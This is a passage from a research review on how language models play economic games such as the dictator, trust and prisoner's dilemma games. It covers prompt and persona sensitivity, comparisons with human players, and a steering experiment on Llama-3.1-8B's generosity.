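DeepSeek's and Grok's long prompts both raised giving in Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, and DeepSeek's also raised it in DeepSeek itself. Claude's prompt produced no significant change. The result for Llama is uncertain, because Einwiller and colleagues also name it among the models whose splits did not change significantly. The change in DeepSeek must have been small, since they describe the model as staying very close to an equal split throughout.

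Researchers who query a model through its API do not normally get the long system prompt used in the chat product. Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini may therefore give less in an experiment with a one-line prompt than they would in a product with a prompt like DeepSeek's.

### Personas

Phelps and Russell tested whether three versions of GPT-3.5 could act out a character. They wrote fifteen short role prompts, three for each of five groups. The altruistic roles included a "selfless philanthropist," and the competitive roles included a "ruthless equities trader." Two of the controls were a participant in a psychology experiment and a helpful assistant, and the third had no role description. In each role, the models played the dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners.

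| Role | Average share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The roles changed behavior in the expected direction, more strongly in the dictator game than in the prisoner's dilemma. The control figure of 18% is far below the equal split that Brookins and DeBacker found in GPT-3.5, probably because Phelps and Russell told every player, whatever its role, that the object was to earn money for itself. Polachek and colleagues used a similar sentence and also saw low gifts.

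The roles also changed how GPT-3.5 reciprocated, but not reliably. In all three versions of the model, the cooperative roles cooperated more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating than with one that opened by defecting. They did not cooperate significantly more with the one that opened by defecting than with a partner that always defected, even though a single cooperative move would have led the tit-for-tat partner to cooperate. The same altruistic roles cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner in the newest version, but cooperated less with uncooperative partners in the two older versions.

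Han and colleagues used a one-line prompt to tell each model that it was either cooperative or selfish. The next table shows how many points more each model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. A negative number means the model cooperated more when told it was selfish.

| Model | Penalties of 1 or less | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
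| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

At the two smallest factors, where no penalty exceeds 1, every model cooperated more as a selfish player. At larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated less as selfish players, as expected, but Grok and Qwen still cooperated more at every factor. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause.

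The cover story may partly explain this. In ordinary speech, a cooperative suspect is one who helps the police, which in the prisoner's dilemma means betraying the other prisoner. A model that interpreted the persona this way would defect because the prompt called it cooperative. But this cannot explain why the size of the penalties reversed the effect in Claude and Gemini.

Longer biographies had weaker effects in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four open models 20 invented Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a background, such as a car salesman who always thinks of his own pocket. Each character played fifteen rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona, and the two players talked before each choice. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

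Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds. Characters the researchers had classed as trusting or dutiful cooperated most consistently. The two "analytical" characters, one emotionally detached and the other fond of risk, exploited their partner most. The 160 sessions cover each combination of character, model and temperature setting (0.3 or 0.7) once, so the results for the analytical characters come from only 16 sessions.

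The effect of a character depended on the model. Phi4 and Ministral 3 cooperated at nearly the same high rate at both temperatures and chose to split in every round of most sessions. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 varied much more. Leon and colleagues warn that this makes the effect of the characters hard to separate from each model's default behavior. The opponent, GPT-4.1 mini, had no fixed strategy, which also makes the results harder to interpret. Its cooperation and the conversation before each round may have kept the self-interested characters cooperative.

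### The language of the prompt

Leon and colleagues ran every session in European Portuguese, so their cooperation rates may not hold in English. They cite a 2025 study by Proverbio and colleagues, who tested four models in five languages and found more cooperation with English prompts than with Arabic or Mandarin ones. Han and colleagues used the same five languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic) and found that the language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model. Four of the five models were most sensitive to payoff size when prompted in English.

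These results do not show that a model has a different character in each language, because a mistake in the prompts may explain them. Han and colleagues took their prompts unchanged from an existing test framework, FAIRGAME. The Arabic and Chinese versions list the payoffs as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward, whereas the English version tells it to minimise its penalty. A model that takes the Arabic or Chinese goal literally might treat the largest penalty as the best outcome. Two of Han's team also worked on the 2025 study. If it used the same files, the gap between English and the other two languages could come from the same mistake.

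Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as different prompts rather than translations. They compare payoff factors within one language, where the goal sentence stays the same.

### Designing against unwanted effects

Changing a prompt to reduce one bias can strengthen another. When Brucks and Toubia replaced the letters labelling the options with symbols such as # and %, GPT-4 relied less on the labels but more on order, choosing the first option in 73% of cases instead of 54%. Asking for a justification lowered the order bias from 68% to 58%. Telling GPT-4 that the researchers had randomised the order and labels made almost no difference.

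The successful method was to run every combination of labels, order, framing and justification (32 prompts per question) and take the majority answer. GPT-4 then chose each set half the time. Brucks and Toubia note that a coin flip would pass this test too, so they ran a separate check and found that averaging also improved accuracy.

An average over many prompts can hide how a model plays. Gemma 4 always chose the first action listed when neither had a higher payoff, yet on average it chose each action exactly 50% of the time in Foster's balanced design, which looks like deliberate mixing. Researchers therefore need to report results for each version of the prompt as well as the average.

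Random labels could also make the history of a repeated game harder to follow. According to Affonso's description of his prompts, the letter that stands for cooperation can change from one round to the next. This cancels out a preference for a letter, but a model that tried to reciprocate by copying its partner's last letter would sometimes defect after its partner cooperated. Keeping the letters fixed within a game and changing them between games would avoid the problem.

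Varying the wording also gives a more honest margin of error. Suppose a researcher writes W neutral wordings and collects n answers to each. If w is the standard deviation of the true cooperation rate between wordings, and s is the standard deviation of single answers to one wording, the standard error of the average is

√( w²/W + s²/(W·n) )

Suppose a model cooperates half the time on average, and its cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 15 points across wordings. Individual answers to the same wording then have a standard deviation of about 48 points. A hundred answers to one wording give a standard error of about 16 points. Ten answers to each of ten wordings, the design that Einwiller and colleagues used, give about 7, and one answer to each of a hundred wordings gives 5. More answers to the same prompt cannot reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording, so a study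 with one wording and thousands of trials still has a standard error of about 15 points.

Phelps and Russell drew 30 random combinations of labels, order, pronouns, capital letters and requests for an explanation for each role, and treated them as experimenters treat age differences between human subjects. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, go further with a method for survey questions. They list the defensible versions of a prompt, run many of them on six models and calculate how much of the variance comes from each choice. Applying this method to economic games would show whether a result depends mainly on the model or on the prompt.

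### Which differences between models survive

A change in wording can shift results without affecting comparisons between models. If a new cover story added ten points to every model's cooperation rate, the models' ranking would stay the same. Comparisons become unreliable when the same change moves models by different amounts or in opposite directions, which statisticians call an interaction.

Han and colleagues analyzed 250 combinations of model, language and payoff factor, and found that the interaction between model and factor accounted for three times as much variance as the factor alone. Averaged over languages and personas, Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff factor and the most cooperative at another. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3 at every factor. The ranges for Claude and Qwen overlap, so they can't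 be ranked with confidence.

The identity of the model and its interaction with language still accounted for most of the variance. Large differences between models can therefore survive a change of prompt. But the four models other than Grok moved by 8 to 24 points when only the payoff factor changed, so a 10-point gap measured with one prompt is weak evidence that one model is more cooperative than another.

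In Affonso's games, the 70-point gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 is larger than any shift in Han's table, including Grok's. The gaps between GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are all under eight points, well within the range that a change of units can produce. Affonso's random letters control for label bias in these comparisons, but not for the effects of a cover story or a stated goal.

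Models also differ in how much their gifts change with the prompt, so an average gift describes a steady model such as Claude 3 Haiku far better than an erratic one such as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

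## How closely models match human players

A model can have the same average as people and still play nothing like them. "Human-like" can mean at least four things, and a model can meet one standard while failing the others:

- **Same average.** The model's mean choice equals the human mean, such as a gift of 28% in the dictator game.
- **Same spread.** The model's choices vary as much as people's do, with the same shares giving nothing, half and everything.
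- **Same response to changes.** When an experimenter changes the payoffs, the number of rounds or the partner, the model's choices move in the same direction as people's and by a similar amount.
- **Same errors about others.** When the model predicts what other players will do, it makes the mistakes that people make.

A model that always gives 28% in the dictator game matches the human average, but no known population plays this way. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) draws on the full distribution of gifts from 41 dictator experiments, in which 34.7% of people gave nothing, 25.9% gave half and 8.5% gave everything. The table compares these people with four simple programs, assuming for simplicity that the remaining 30.9% all gave a quarter. Distance is the average number of percentage points by which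 gifts would have to move to turn one set into the other (the Wasserstein distance).

| Program | Average gift | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives 28% | 28% | 22.5 points |
| Always gives half | 50% | 29.3 points |
| Always gives nothing | 0% | 29.2 points |
| Gives nothing 44% of the time and half 56% of the time | 28% | 12.0 points |

Two of the programs give 28% on average, but the one that varies its gifts is almost twice as close to people.

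### A Turing test for behaviour

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) compared ChatGPT with 88,595 people who had played economic games between 2015 and 2023 on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. The players came from 59 countries, but most were high school or college students, and 57% of the sessions took place in the United States.

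The games were the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, a five-round prisoner's dilemma, a four-player public goods game, and a "bomb risk" game. In the bomb risk game, which measures only caution, a single player opens as many of 100 boxes as they like and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023 played each role 30 times in separate sessions, with the same instructions as the human players.

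Alan Turing proposed that a machine passes for human if an examiner cannot tell it from a person. Mei and colleagues turned this into a calculation:

1. Draw one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random.
2. Look up how common each choice is among people.
3. The more common choice wins, and equally common choices tie.

Repeating this 10,000 times estimates the model's win rate, which is

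W = Σ (share of the model's answers on choice k) × (share of people who made a rarer choice than k)

with the sum running over every possible choice k. When both choices come from people, each side wins 39.5% of the time on average and the rest are ties. GPT-4 won 45.2% of its comparisons and lost 31.3%, so it passed. GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%, so it failed.

The next table breaks down GPT-4's results. Its last two columns show what a randomly chosen human player would earn when paired with another person and when paired with GPT-4.

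| Role | GPT-4 wins | Person wins | Partner's earnings with a person | Partner's earnings with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 33.9% | $25.68 | $50.00 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 0% | $35.19 | $45.98 |
| Ultimatum responder | 38.8% | 42.6% | $33.51 | $39.60 |
| Investor | 24.8% | 65.2% | $76.03 | $84.13 |
| Trustee who has received $50, tripled | 53.0% | 28.4% | $109.21 | $139.17 |
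| Public goods | 63.4% | 15.9% | $9.04 | $9.69 |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 15.5% | | |
| Prisoner's dilemma, round one | 3.8% | 50.3% | $345.12 | $531.31 |

GPT-4 left its partner better off than people did in every game with a partner. As a trustee, it returned about $89 of the $150 it held, while people returned about $59. Its generosity made it least like people in the prisoner's dilemma, where it cooperated in the first round 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people. It also matched people poorly as an investor, generally sending about half its money while people tended towards one extreme or the other.

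A player can do well on the test by making the most common choice, even if its choices don't vary as people's do. GPT-4 gave exactly half in all its dictator games. GPT-4's results imply that 20.6% of people gave half and 33.9% gave a single, more popular amount, almost certainly nothing. A program that always gave nothing would therefore win 66.1% of its comparisons and tie the rest, even though it was among the furthest from people in the example above. Mei and colleagues note that an examiner who also knew how the chatbot usually played would identify it more often, because its choices are uniform.

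They also estimated what the players seemed to be maximising, using a weighted average of a player's own payoff and the partner's. The best-fitting weight on a player's own payoff was 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people. A dictator with a weight of 0.5 has no reason to prefer any division, because the two payoffs always add up to $100, so this formula cannot explain why GPT-4 always gives half. A second version with square roots can, and at equal weights it describes the same altruist as the square-root formula in the dictator game section. In the ultimatum game, a purely selfish player fitted the chatbots best, so no single set of weights fits all the games.

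There is less evidence on how GPT-4 responds to changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, when GPT-4 cooperated in round one, it kept cooperating if its partner had also cooperated, and it switched to defection in every session if its partner had defected. Most people did the same, though less uniformly. But the chatbots often went back to cooperating while the partner continued to defect. Mei and colleagues also gave the models occupations. As a mathematician, GPT-4 usually accepted $1 in the ultimatum game, and as a legislator it usually demanded $50. They did not make the same changes with people, and they describe this part of the work as far from systematic.

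Zheng and colleagues' rerun of Dal Bó's experiment is a better test because people had faced the same changes. Four of the six models moved in the opposite direction from people as another round became more likely.

### Later chatbots

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same games to the leading models of five companies in mid-2024 and collected 50 answers from each model for every role. The team shares members with Mei's, but a different team ran the trust games with 53 personas. The table gives Xie and Liu's averages over all the games.

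| Player | Wins | Losses | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 24.1% | 22.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 36.0% | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 37.2% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 43.5% | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 52.9% | 22.2 |

Xie and colleagues describe all five models as remarkably able to pass the test, but Claude and Gemini lost more often than they won, as GPT-3.5 did when it failed. Win rates are also a poor guide to how closely a model matches human players. Llama had the highest win rate and Gemini the lowest, yet they were equally far from human players.

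Four of the five models, GPT-4o, Llama, Claude and Mistral, resembled one another more than they resembled people, with distances between them ranging from 4.5 to 12.5. Most of the models split the money equally in the dictator game, and these four cooperated in at least 94% of their prisoner's dilemma games. Gemini, the fifth model, cooperated in 60% and often offered its partner $90 to $99 out of $100 in the ultimatum game.

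Of the 17 model versions that Xie and colleagues tested, a GPT-3.5 version from June 2023 played most like people, probably because its choices were more varied. More capable models did not come closer to the variety of a human population. The newest GPT-4 version they tested varied less than older ones in every game except bomb risk, and the smaller Claude 3 and Llama 3 models varied more than the larger ones.

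### Predicting people and playing oneself

A model may be able to predict how people play even if it plays differently itself. Capraro and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator game experiments in 12 countries. For each experiment, they asked it to imagine 1,000 people from that country and estimate how many would make each choice. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat got the same task but often misunderstood it.

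| Standard dictator game | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift (94 experiments) | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Give nothing (41 experiments) | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half (41 experiments) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything (41 experiments) | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that gifts in dictator games cluster at nothing, half and everything, but it overestimated how much people give. The error was larger in eight experiments where the dictator could also take money from the other player. People took about 17% on average, while GPT-4 predicted they would give about 18%.

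In another group of experiments, dictators could only choose between a selfish and an altruistic option, and the researchers varied the verb used to describe the options. When the selfish option was to "steal", 29% of people chose the altruistic one, compared with 5% when the altruistic option was to "boost" the other player. GPT-4 correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, but it overestimated both rates, at 55% and 37%.

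When asked to forecast how people would play, GPT-4 described a varied population in which fewer than one person in six gives half, but when it played the game itself in Mei and colleagues' study, it gave half every time. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the difference is too large to treat forecasting and playing as the same task. Researchers who have the model play will miss most of the variation among people, while a forecast will include that variation but overstate the number of very generous people.

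Describing a distribution of choices is also a different task from sampling from it. Foster's matching-pennies experiments, where models seldom mixed two equally good actions, suggest that models are poor at sampling. The direct test in the dictator game is to ask a model what share of people give each amount, have it answer many times as a randomly chosen person, and compare the two distributions.

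It is unclear whether people would make the same optimistic error as GPT-4, because Capraro and colleagues compared its forecasts with what people did, not with what people would have forecast. They suggest that the optimism could come from the training text or from post-training meant to make answers agreeable. GPT-4's accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a study was published before 2021, roughly when its training data ended.

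### Putting the variation back

Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested decision models, which read a question and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. These probabilities can stand for the shares of a population that choose each option. Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models on several tasks, including every game in Mei and colleagues' set except the prisoner's dilemma. They sorted the numerical answers into ten equal ranges.

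The four decision models that rank highest on a general benchmark had a smaller distance to people than the language models did in 79 of 80 paired comparisons. On the Turing test, however, every language model beat all four. Several language models scored higher than people do against one another, which happens when a model concentrates on the most common human answer.

Some of the decision models' advantage comes from spreading their answers out. A program that picks each range equally often scored well on distance from human answers, because those answers are nearly uniform in some of these games. Only the four leading decision models were significantly closer to people than this program. The decision models' good distance scores are therefore better evidence that language models vary too little than that decision models have learned how people vary.

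Saxena and colleagues also tested how models respond to changes in wages, using data from a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one. As the wage gap changed, people's choices shifted gradually, and so did those of the leading decision models, but the language models switched abruptly. The researchers first corrected for the effect of the 25 to 30% or so of applicants who had chosen without paying attention.

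Matching the spread of choices in each game does not show that each simulated person would play across several games as a real person does. To address this, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a language model short numerical profiles, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". They searched for the profiles whose choices best matched 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) with five levels each, or 125 possible types, were enough for a close match.

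Jackson and colleagues fitted a profile to each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. These profiles fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. For almost everyone, a profile fitted to all but one of their games predicted their choice in the remaining game well.

Altruism and fairness may still play a part in how people share. Jackson and colleagues warn that the labels may not mean what they seem to, since nobody knows how the model turns "Trust: 5" into a choice, and a model told that it is trusting may also give more. Three of the five researchers hold stakes in MobLab, the company behind the classroom platform.

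*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task, simulating new people playing under new rules. A language model read the records of people in earlier experiments and scored each person from 0 to 10 on traits drawn from the research literature. A second model then used these profiles to simulate public goods games, three-way bargaining and a game of guessing how far ahead others think. In all three, profiles with a single well-chosen trait matched the new human results better than general-purpose personas or no profile. Adding more traits gave no clear benefit, and some traits made the simulation worse than using no profile.

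Na and colleagues found that profiles built from one type of game were unreliable for another, and sometimes did worse than no profile at all. Jackson and colleagues' result was more encouraging, but they predicted the same people in well-known games, while Na and colleagues tested profiles across quite different games and different people.

In both studies, the researchers selected the profiles by comparing simulations with human choices. The profiles' success shows that a model can act out many kinds of player when told which kind to be, but it does not make the model's unprompted play more human.

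### Baselines that do not match

Even a precise comparison with people can mislead if the people and the model played under different conditions. The human cooperation rate of 37% that Affonso cites comes from people who played once, while his models' rates cover games that usually lasted ten rounds. The same strategy can produce very different rates in these two settings. A tit-for-tat player cooperates 100% of the time in a single round, but only 55% of the time over ten rounds if half its opponents always cooperate and half always defect.

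Human cooperation rates also depend on the game's design. People cooperated 10% of the time in Dal Bó's one-round games and 38% when there was a 75% chance of another round, and 45% of MobLab players cooperated in the first of five rounds. A model that cooperates 40% of the time does so four times as often as the first group but slightly less often than the third. Zheng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reusing Dal Bó's design, though their models played against other models and his subjects played against people.

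A model loses nothing by giving money away, so it is closer to someone answering a survey than to a dictator playing for real money. Saxena and colleagues cite research in which people's stated choices did not always match their real ones. The fairest comparison would be with people who also answer hypothetically, which would show how much of the gap between 28% and half comes from the absence of real money.

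The spread of choices needs its own baseline. Mei and colleagues point out that they usually had one choice from each of many people, but many choices from one model. For people, statisticians can split the variation into two parts:

total variance = variance between people + average variance within one person

Repeated answers from a model measure only the equivalent of variation within one person. The narrow variation that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o therefore cannot show that it is more rigid than an individual, who might also give half every time. Asking the same people to play 30 times would show whether it is. For a simulated population, the narrow spread is a failure even if individuals are just as consistent. Mei and colleagues add that the narrow spread also matters in deployment, because a single chatbot deals with huge numbers of people.

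There is no single human population to match. Among the experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected, the average gift under ordinary conditions was 12% in one Spanish study and 45% in one American study. A model that gives 40% would be much more generous than the average Spanish participant and slightly less generous than the average American one.

### Whether people are the right standard

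A model that stands in for human subjects should be judged by how closely it matches people, on all four kinds of likeness. A model that acts on someone's behalf has a different job. Mei and colleagues view GPT-4's departures from human play favourably because it was more altruistic and cooperative than people, and they suggest that this may suit it to negotiation, dispute resolution or caregiving. But being generous with a client's money may not make it a good negotiator.

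In Niszczota and Antoniou's dictator experiment, British participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate division for both humans and models. However, they rated models lower than humans for eight of the eleven divisions, including every one in which the dictator kept at least half. Ratings were on a four-point scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The largest gap, when the recipient got £4, was 0.21, only about a third of one step on the scale.

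The gap was not significant for gifts of £8 or more. Nearly twice as many participants rated giving away the whole £10 highest when a model was deciding as when a person was. Some people evidently expect more generosity from a model than from a person, even when the model is giving away its user's money.

A second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it was to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. They rated refusing a low offer as no more appropriate when a model had made it than when a person had. They rated refusing an offer of more than half as more appropriate when it came from a model, by 0.12 to 0.17 on the same scale. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people dislike it when a model is unfair to the person it represents. By this standard, Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers of $90 or more are too high, and the equal offers that most other models make are about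 right.

People's judgments of what is appropriate may not predict what they do. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which players refused low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, but refused high offers from an AI less often. Those players made actual choices over repeated rounds, while Niszczota and Antoniou's participants judged a single offer to somebody else.

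## Whether the behaviour is a disposition learned in training

Comparing models with people shows how unusual a model's play is, but not what causes it. Affonso attributes the patterns in his data, which he calls "strategic personalities", to each developer's training. If he is right, a company could measure a model's cooperativeness once and expect the same tendency in other tasks, and a developer could strengthen or remove that tendency.

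The claim rests on four premises:

1. The model's choices hold when only irrelevant details of the prompt change.
2. They carry over to other games in which the same motive applies.
3. Something inside the model drives them.
4. Training put it there.

The claims that the behaviour comes from inside the model and that it comes from training are trivially true if read loosely, because everything a model does comes from its internal calculations, and training set the numbers used in them. To be informative, the first claim has to mean that an identifiable part of the model does the same job in several games, and the second has to name a stage of training. A model first learns from an enormous body of text (pretraining), and then its developer shapes how it answers (post-training). Fairness learned in pretraining reflects what people have written about sharing, while fairness learned in post-training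 reflects the developer's choices, whether or not the developer had fairness in mind.

### Choices that hold when nothing relevant changes

In experiments with wording, large differences between models persisted when the prompt was reworded, but small ones often didn't. Two studies from 2026 tested stability outside the social games, using choices with no well-known answer.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to answer at once with a single letter. A model calculates a score for every possible next word, so the gap between the scores of the two letters shows how strongly it favours one portfolio. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly from the seven open models and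 estimated the preferences of the five commercial ones from repeated answers. They then fitted the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures the model's risk aversion and is unrelated to the β in the Fehr–Schmidt formula.

Every model was risk-averse, with values of β from 0.003 to 0.011. Compared with a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% adds 5 to the return and 875 to the bracket. A model therefore prefers the riskier portfolio only if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. At their fitted values, Qwen3-14B (0.003) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.005) would take the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o (0.007) and Ministral 3 8B (0.011) would take the safer one.

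The rankings were coherent. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it almost always preferred the first to the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest on this test, at 86%.

Irrelevant changes still affected the models. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two should not change the odds between those two, but it did. Gemma 4 31B's average score on this test corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama-3.1-8B's to a change of about 17%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the strength of its preference isn't, which matters only when the model is close to indifferent. Their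 rankings average over both orders of each pair, so a user who asks once may get an answer that differs from the ranking.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty models from ten developers choose between pairs of tasks, such as two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work, and then start on the one they picked. More capable models had fewer incoherent cycles of preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For questions, the correlation between cycles and a general index of ability was −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that strongly favoured one position. For professional tasks, the correlation without the models that had a strong position bias was −0.25, which is not statistically significant.

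Models can therefore have fairly stable preferences, and the more capable ones seem to be more consistent about some of them. But neither study put another player's money at stake, so the results don't show that a preference for fair shares is equally stable.

### From one game to another

Llama-3.1-8B, the small open model that Zhang and colleagues studied, provides the clearest test of whether generosity carries over from one game to another. It gave 46.4% of $100 in the dictator game but sent only 16.4% as the investor in the trust game.

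An investor who expects nothing back is playing a dictator game in which every dollar given is tripled. The prompt did not mention the trustee having any money, so the amounts below assume the trustee starts with nothing. An investor who gives half by convention would send $50. An inequity-averse investor would send $25, which leaves both players with $75. An altruist who maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs would send $75. Any hope of repayment would be a reason to send more. Caution doesn't justify sending less than $25, because even if the trustee kept everything, both players would have more than the $50 each gets when the model splits $100 as a dictator. All three explanations of the equal split therefore predict a larger investment than Llama made.

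Both numbers also fit a player who wants the recipient to end up with about $50 at the lowest cost. Such a player gives $50 as a dictator but sends only about $17 as an investor, because the experimenter triples the investment. Llama's average investment would give the trustee $49.20. The match could be a coincidence, since both figures are averages over several possible answers. A dictator game with a multiplier of 4 would test this explanation, because such a player would give only $12.50. Zhang and colleagues ran that game but plotted the gifts without stating an average.

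A simpler explanation is that the two prompts suggest different kinds of task. The dictator prompt asks the model to "divide" the money, while the trust prompt asks how much to "send" from its endowment to someone who "may" return some of it. Llama may have learned that people divide things equally and send money carefully. If so, it is generous when asked to divide money, but not in every situation that calls for generosity.

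Affonso's evidence is broader, because he tested 25 models on games of every type. Trust and cooperation went together at the extremes. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest cooperation rate and the lowest trust index, 0.03, while Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in about 70% of its choices and had the highest trust index, 0.66. But when two players each claimed a share of a sum, the models claimed between 32% and 51% whatever their cooperation rates. Affonso concludes that cooperation and tough bargaining vary independently.

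He has little evidence for this, though. The 32–51% range comes from games that models played against one another, and the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time never played other models. Anthropic's models also claimed less than OpenAI's newest ones, which suggests the most cooperative models may be somewhat softer bargainers after all.

He also checked how many underlying dimensions are needed to describe the models' behaviour across games. The largest accounted for 24.8% of the variance and the next for 10.1%. If a single trait of niceness governed everything, it would account for much more. But his measures include how predictable a model was and how its play changed near the end of a game, so they aren't a clean test of generosity.

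Jackson and colleagues tested people in a better way, by fitting a short profile to all but one of a person's games and using it to predict the remaining one. Nobody has reported the same test for the unprompted play of models. To support the claim that a model's behaviour carries over between games, its other games would have to predict the missing one better than the average of all models does.

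### Inside Llama-3.1-8B

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that produces its gifts. As the model processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. Each number mixes many ideas together, so it has no clear meaning on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately, that rewrites the list as a sum of a few components, called features, drawn from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sadness or splitting things into parts.

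The study had six steps:

1. The researchers wrote two prompts for the dictator game that differed in one word. One called the model a generous decision maker and the other a selfish one. They recorded the activity in each layer at the end of each prompt and subtracted one record from the other.
2. They gave every feature a score for how far it pointed in the direction of that difference.
3. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money, used words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or described the task differently. They kept only features that scored highly in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way, and took the top 2,048 out of more than eight million.
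4. They checked which other tasks activated these features. They found 328 that were relatively more active in problems with several steps, such as school mathematics, and 327 that were more active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. They left the other 1,393 unclassified.
5. They ran the selfish prompt with the features set to their values from the generous prompt, and the reverse.
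6. They combined the differences in the 655 classified features into a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to the model's activity in any game.

Under the generous prompt, giving the 328 problem-solving features their selfish values lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and doing so to a random set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points. Average gifts under the two prompts differed by 27 points, so the 328 features account for more than a third of the gap in this direction.

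For the steering vector, the researchers used a neutral prompt that described no character. In each layer they replaced the activity h with

h′ = h + αf

where f is the vector and α sets the strength of the push. Positive values of α moved gifts towards an equal split, and negative values moved them towards zero. With α = 1, the same vector raised Llama's average investment in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%. With α = −1, the investment fell to 2.8%. Contributions in a public goods game and both roles in the ultimatum game also moved in the expected direction.

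### What steering shows

The experiment provides causal evidence, because it changed the model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same. A vector built from dictator game prompts also worked in other games, which shows that several games draw on some of the same internal processes. This is the best evidence so far that a model's social choices have a common internal cause.

The steering experiment does not show that these features set the size of the gift without steering. The researchers found the features by comparing two assigned roles, so the model may use them to act out an instruction. With no role in the prompt, the model's average gift was already 90% of the way from the selfish role's average to the generous role's. If the features produce this default, their values under the neutral prompt should be close to those under the generous prompt, and switching them off under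 the neutral prompt should change the gift. If the gift stayed at 46%, something else would have to produce the default.

The features may also represent amounts more than motives. Zhang and colleagues labelled each feature by the ten words or numbers it made more likely. They called a feature "self-interested" if the list included words such as "zero", "0", "low" or "all", and "fairness" if it included words such as "half", "equal", "50" or "60". They labelled 67.4% of the features they could link to strategy as self-interested and 32.6% as fairness. But the model had to answer with a number, so a feature that makes "0" more likely lowers the gift whatever the model's attitude to the other player.

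A push towards the number 50 can't fully explain the effect of steering, however. Steering also raised contributions in the public goods game, where the model had only $20 to contribute, and the features had to behave consistently when half the money was $10, $35 or $64. A push away from zero and towards the middle of the range would fit all of these results, and it would explain why steering raised both the model's offers and its demands in the ultimatum game.

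The researchers' control was a set of three puzzles with numerical answers, which the vector hardly affected. Each puzzle has one correct answer, so a model that is confident of its answer is unlikely to change it much. A stricter control would be a question with no correct answer and no other player, such as how much of $100 to put into a risky asset. Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to a question of this kind, but as a test of related preferences rather than as a control, and they gave the results only as plotted distributions.

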